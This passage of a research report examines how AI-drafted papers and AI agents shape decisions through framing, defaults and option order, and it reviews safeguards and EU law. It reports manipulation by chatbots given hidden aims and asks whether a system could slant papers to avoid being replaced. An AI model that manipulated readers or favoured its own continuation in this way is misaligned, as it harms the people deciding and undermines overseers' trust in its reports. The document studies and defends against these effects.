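In principle, a system could present options selectively to serve an aim that nobody gave it. None of the experiments above tests this. Akbulut and colleagues wrote the hidden goal into Gemini's instructions, so the 8.8% figure shows that a model may use manipulative techniques without being told to, but not that Gemini had a goal of its own.

A more relevant test would give the system no goal and ask it to prepare papers on decisions that affect it, such as whether to replace it with a competitor's product. If the papers consistently favoured keeping the system, whatever their readers wanted to hear, that would be some evidence of an aim, but not proof, because the system could have learned to praise software from promotional text in its training data.

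The other two causes should leave different patterns. If an instruction causes the slant, it should disappear when the operator removes that instruction. If training on approval causes it, the slant should match the readers' preferences, so that papers favour the certain plan when the board is cautious and the gamble when it is bold.

### When an AI agent makes the decision

An organisation can also let an AI agent choose the supplier or approve the proposal. Three studies from September and October 2026 suggest that agents respond to presentation too, though not always in the way people do. The organisation therefore can't assume that an agent will ignore a ticked box just because software doesn't get tired or feel attached to the status quo.

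Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop displayed the products neutrally, preselected one, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of the agents in each group saw one set of products promoted and half saw the other, so agents that ignored the promotion should have picked the promoted product about 50% of the time.

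| Display | Promoted product chosen, reasoning off | Promoted product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Letting a model reason in text before it acts weakened the default's effect on average, but the models varied widely. Reasoning cut how often Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which removed the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it almost every time. The agents also responded more strongly to the default than the human shoppers in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings.

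The satisfaction label's effect is poor evidence of irrationality, because other customers' satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose a product. The default's effect is better evidence that presentation matters. But the agents' only instruction was to pick the products they preferred, with no budget or other criteria, so keeping the preselected one did no obvious harm. The experiment doesn't show that they would have kept a product that was clearly worse for the user.

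*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) varied the sentence that introduces a default. The researchers gave seven models two games for groups of four. In the first, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. In the second, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, which are lost if the group's total falls short of 60. The researchers directly read the probability each model calculated for each possible answer. The table shows the average rise in a number's probability, in percentage points, when the prompt filled in that number beforehand.

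| How the prompt described the number | Taking tokens | Contributing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected, but you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| Suggested by the system | 70 | 32 |

Inviting the model to select whatever it preferred weakened the default in both games. Small changes in wording could have a large effect on a single model. In the first game, GPT-5.4 gave the number 26 a probability of 27% when the prompt called it "pre-selected" and 88% when the prompt called it "pre-filled", although none of the strategies the researchers considered would lead a player to take 26 tokens.

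Montero-Porras and colleagues found that testing an agent with one wording may reveal little about how it will respond to another. They also conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but their results don't establish this, because they did not calculate how much of the variation came from each. With 26 as the default, the choice of model made a large difference, since GPT-5.1 stayed above 90% under all four wordings and Llama 3.3 never exceeded 1%. The models also made each decision once, with reasoning off, and Halimeh and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning might have weakened the defaults.

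Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, so that other software can act on the result. On a problem based on one by Tversky and Kahneman, Jev chose the certain option in every response to the gain wording and in 97% of responses to the loss wording, but the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points. Jev's reported confidence implies that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% to about 60%.

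Such a change matters if the organisation has set an approval threshold. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. Under the same rule, software using Jev would approve the certain plan automatically if the paper described gains but refer it to a person if the paper described losses, even though the plan would come first both times.

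The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of choosing the risky option by about 11 percentage points. The order of the options also mattered. In a choice between eliminating one risk completely and preventing more harm overall, Jev picked the option that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it came second and 65.6% when it came first. Each figure comes from 250 repetitions of one question, so it measures how stable Jev's answer to that question is, not how often order would matter in other decisions.

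If one AI system drafts a proposal and another approves it, a slant in the draft could affect the outcome without any person reading it. None of the three studies tested this arrangement, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### AI drafters compared with human ones

Human authors also choose wording that suits their case, as Sher and McKenzie found. An organisation that stopped using an AI drafter would still get slanted papers, so the useful comparison is between the AI's slant and that of the person who would otherwise have written the paper.

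The AI's slant may be more uniform than that of many different managers. Suppose managers write the 400 proposals, and their wording raises approval to 60% for half the proposals and lowers it to 40% for the rest. The total approved stays at 200, although some of the wrong proposals pass. A single AI system could slant all 400 in the same direction. This is an inference, and managers who want their projects funded may also all exaggerate in the same direction.

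An AI can improve decisions while steering them, as happened when medical participants answered more exam questions correctly after reading an AI's analyses. Suppose that 200 of the 400 proposals are good and 200 are bad. Without help, reviewers approve 120 good ones and 80 bad ones, which makes 160 mistakes. With an AI's analysis, they approve 160 good ones and 100 bad ones, which makes 140 mistakes. The AI has pushed them towards approval and made them more accurate. Whether the organisation is better off depends on how much harm a bad project does compared with a missed opportunity.

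Staff may also discount what they read. Advice from a chatbot did not detectably change people's donations, and in the supplement task even a model with a hidden goal was less effective than a set of cards. But to discount a paper sensibly, staff need some idea of which way it is biased. A director who knows that the system favours plan A can allow for that and still use its forecasts, while one who merely distrusts AI can only give the whole paper less weight, including the parts that would have improved the decision.

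## Tests of safeguards against steering by presentation

An obvious safeguard is to tell readers which way a text is slanted, because a director who knows the slant of an AI's paper can allow for it. Researchers have tried this with persuasive chatbots and with defaults, and the results differ. Other safeguards change how people make the decision, check afterwards whether the presentation affected it, or ban some techniques by law. The evidence that safeguards change decisions is uneven, and for a few there is none.

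### Live labels on a chatbot's tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might steer them towards high-risk decisions. Everyone used the same chatbot, but 238 participants also had DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation during the conversation.

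After the third reply, a notice told these participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), how it might work on them, and the hidden incentive behind it.

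Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The average rating moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78% (d = 0.50). The margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 4 points. The labels also made people less inclined to act on the advice (d = 0.52), although Smith and colleagues asked only about intentions.

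The labels had this effect without including instructions on how to respond. About 40% of messages from people who saw the labels showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People apparently discounted the advice without arguing about it.

No other safeguard against an AI's influence has such a clear result, but the test was an easy one. The chatbot planned each reply by choosing a tactic and an incentive, and DISARM took its labels directly from that plan. An organisation that buys an AI system would usually have only the text. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all. (Its kappa was 0.11 at most, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.)

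Every participant also faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped people tell good advice from bad. They may have stopped trusting the chatbot after the first notice. To find out, a researcher could give one group the notice without the labels and show another group an honest chatbot's replies with false labels. If people rejected honest advice as firmly as manipulative advice, the labels would protect them only by leading them to reject the chatbot's advice whether or not it was good.

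It is also unclear whether labels would help with the 600-jobs paper. Flattery and false urgency are recognisable as pressure, but "200 jobs saved" is true and sounds neutral. A label would have to point out that the paper counts jobs saved and could have counted jobs lost. Smith and colleagues did not test such labels.

### Telling people about a default

Experiments on defaults come closer, because a ticked box is as neutral in tone as the word "saved". Most of the researchers who ran them wanted to know whether a government could be open about its defaults without making them useless, which is the opposite of the board's worry. If a default still works after disclosure, the government can be open and keep using it, but disclosure hasn't given the board the protection it wants.

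In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete an imaginary advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. For five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, the form preselected either prolonging life or avoiding discomfort. Some learned about the defaults before filling in the form and others only afterwards.

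| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort when it was the default | Chose comfort when prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect, but the 7-point reduction could easily be due to chance, because the published percentages imply groups of only about 100 to 130 people. The warning also told participants that others had the opposite default, which gave them a good reason not to read the preselected answer as a recommendation. A simple notice on a board paper would not give readers that reason.

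Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, told people how a default was meant to influence them. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate at a university. Without an explanation, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, compared with 6% when it was not. A sign explaining the default and its purpose changed these figures only to 90% and 2%. Across four other experiments, the default's average effect was d = 1.16 without disclosure and 1.29 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

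In one experiment, participants imagined a landlord who admitted that he wanted tenants to choose energy-saving upgrades so that he would get a tax break. Even with this self-interested motive, explaining the default before people chose, rather than afterwards, made no detectable difference to its effect.

Another experiment with a landlord may help explain why DISARM did better. Participants could pay for premium extras in their flat, which were either included by default or not. When the landlord disclosed the purpose of the default, people chose fewer extras on average (4.9 instead of 6.1), but the gap between the two defaults stayed about the same. They resisted the landlord's aim but didn't correct for the default's influence on them. DISARM revealed the chatbot's aim as well as its tactics, and people may find it easier to resist an aim than to undo the effect of a default. If so, a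 notice that "this system favours plan A" might protect directors better than one explaining how ticked boxes work.

Disclosure can even help whoever set the default. In the same experiment, participants thought the landlord's arrangement was fairer when he had explained its purpose. A software vendor could therefore improve its reputation by disclosing the purpose of a default, without losing influence over users' choices.

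Reviews of this research mostly agree that disclosure does not weaken defaults, though they draw on few studies. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, found only four direct comparisons of defaults with and without disclosure among 61 studies. In one, a default raised the average donation to a climate fund from €1.82 to €2.95, and the average was about €3 with a notice that the default might influence decisions. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* and found that transparency, if anything, made nudges slightly more effective at changing behaviour.

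One possible reason is that disclosure can sound like a recommendation. In the experiments in *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, people who received a disclosure thought that whoever set the default endorsed it more strongly than people who did not receive one thought. *Nudgeability* describes a similar result, in which a default had more influence on students' imaginary course choices when they knew it came from the university administration.

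These conclusions are less secure than they appear from the number of results. According to *'Fear of the Light'?*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, only two of the studies took place in the field. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) disputes the usual conclusion that disclosure makes no difference, on methodological grounds. A short notice is still a poor choice as a board's only protection, because the largest benefit anyone has shown is a possible reduction of a few points.

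### Changing how the decision is made

An organisation can instead change the paper or the form. The simplest change is to print both frames. The paper would show that plan A saves 200 jobs and loses 400, and would list the jobs saved and lost for each possible result of plan B.

DeKay's complete descriptions are the closest test. They reduced the framing effect but left a gap of about 10 points, which he suspects comes from uneven phrases such as "not saved". A paper could avoid such phrases by using "saved" and "lost" for both plans, a plausible but untested safeguard. Showing people one wording and then the other seems less promising, because the Norwegian professionals saw both and still showed a small framing effect.

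Two-frame presentation works only where a statement has an exact counterpart. A page about the cost of redundancy payments has none, so somebody would still have to decide what other pages to include.

Asking for reasons could help counter the effects of emphasis as well as wording. Asking people to give reasons for the neglected option first shrinks framing effects, but perhaps only by pushing people towards that option. Steffel and colleagues made a more even-handed request: they encouraged people to explain why they preferred the default or its alternative, which reduced the default's effect. A decision form could ask each director for a reason in favour of each plan, with plan A first on half of the forms and plan B first on the other half so that the order doesn't steer the group.

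Requiring an active choice removes the tick. In a study Lemken describes, 17.7% of people buying bus tickets paid to offset their carbon emissions when they could ignore an empty box, and 26.5% did when they had to answer yes or no. But a blank form may not undo the effect of an earlier default. Loewenstein and colleagues had everyone complete the advance directive a second time, with nothing preselected. Those who had just learned about the defaults still differed by 11 points depending on which default they had seen earlier. The board's form would therefore need to be blank the first time a director opens it.

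Requiring an active choice also can't remove every default, because doing nothing still has consequences. If the organisation will run out of money in June, a board that keeps postponing the decision is in effect choosing insolvency.

A second author could also write a separate summary. No published experiment seems to have tested this as a protection against an AI's framing. Yaniv's study found that discussion weakened the framing effect in groups whose members had read different frames, which gives some reason for optimism. Before they meet, half of the directors could read the AI's summary and half could read the second author's.

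The second author would have to start from the managers' forty pages of forecasts, because rewriting only the AI's page can't restore a plan that the page left out. A second AI system might share the first one's habits, particularly if both learned from similar feedback. Telling the original system to preserve the tone of its sources is no substitute, because that instruction did not help the model in the earlier audit of summaries.

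### Testing two versions of the same paper

An organisation can also use a paired-version test to find out whether presentation affects its own decisions. It prepares two equivalent versions of each routine paper. For example, a bank could describe the same loan as having a 92% chance of repayment or an 8% chance of default. Someone checks that both versions contain the same facts, and a random draw determines which one the approver sees. The bank then compares the approval rates for the two versions. Because the draw is random, the loans described each way should be equally good on average.

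The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the approval rates under the two versions. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power) requires about this many decisions per version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the bell-curve value for the threshold and 0.84 is the value for the power. For a move from 50% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

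| Approval rates under the two versions | Decisions needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 56% | 1,083 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,057 |

An organisation that considers 400 finely balanced proposals a year would need almost two years to detect the 10-point effect, and would have about a 50% chance of detecting it after one year. A board that considers 30 papers a year would need about 26 years. Detecting an effect of 6 points, about the size found among the Norwegian professionals, would take the larger organisation more than five years. The method therefore suits banks, insurers and purchasing departments that make thousands of similar decisions.

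Some approvers are stricter than others, so each should receive a random mixture of both versions. If a committee of five votes on a loan, that counts as one decision, not five. The organisation should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference will find effects that aren't there.

Comparing two opposite wordings measures how easily wording sways approvers, but not whether the AI system is swaying them. To measure that, testers should compare the system's own draft with a neutral rewrite that contains the same facts. A difference in approval rates would show the net effect of the system's choices, whether they came from an instruction, training or something else.

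The test is much easier when an AI agent makes the decision. The organisation can give the agent both versions of the same case in separate sessions and compare its answers. This wouldn't work with a director, who would remember the first version. The agent's answers may vary by chance, so each version needs several runs, but the organisation can check even a single important decision in an afternoon.

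### What EU law prohibits

European Union law bans some forms of manipulation by AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 and was still in force in October 2026, covers subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Companies may not sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs such a technique if all of these conditions hold:

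- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

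The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The ban can also apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its purpose and lets people judge for themselves.

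Ordinary framing inside a firm would probably fall outside the ban. A paper that says "200 jobs saved" gives directors the figures they need to work out the losses, and they can question the managers who supplied those figures, so it would be hard to argue that the wording appreciably impaired their ability to decide. The harm condition is easier to meet in this case, because harm to other people counts under the law and redundancy can seriously damage employees' finances. In routine approvals, each decision may do too little harm to qualify. A system that hid a plan or invented a deadline would be closer to the deception the law describes.

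The condition about what people would otherwise have decided is also difficult to prove. Suppose a paired-version test shows that a system's wording raises approvals from 50% to 60%. If the wording didn't cause anyone to refuse who would otherwise have approved, one in six of the approvals would not have happened under the other version. The test would be good evidence that the system influences decisions, but it would not identify which decisions changed.
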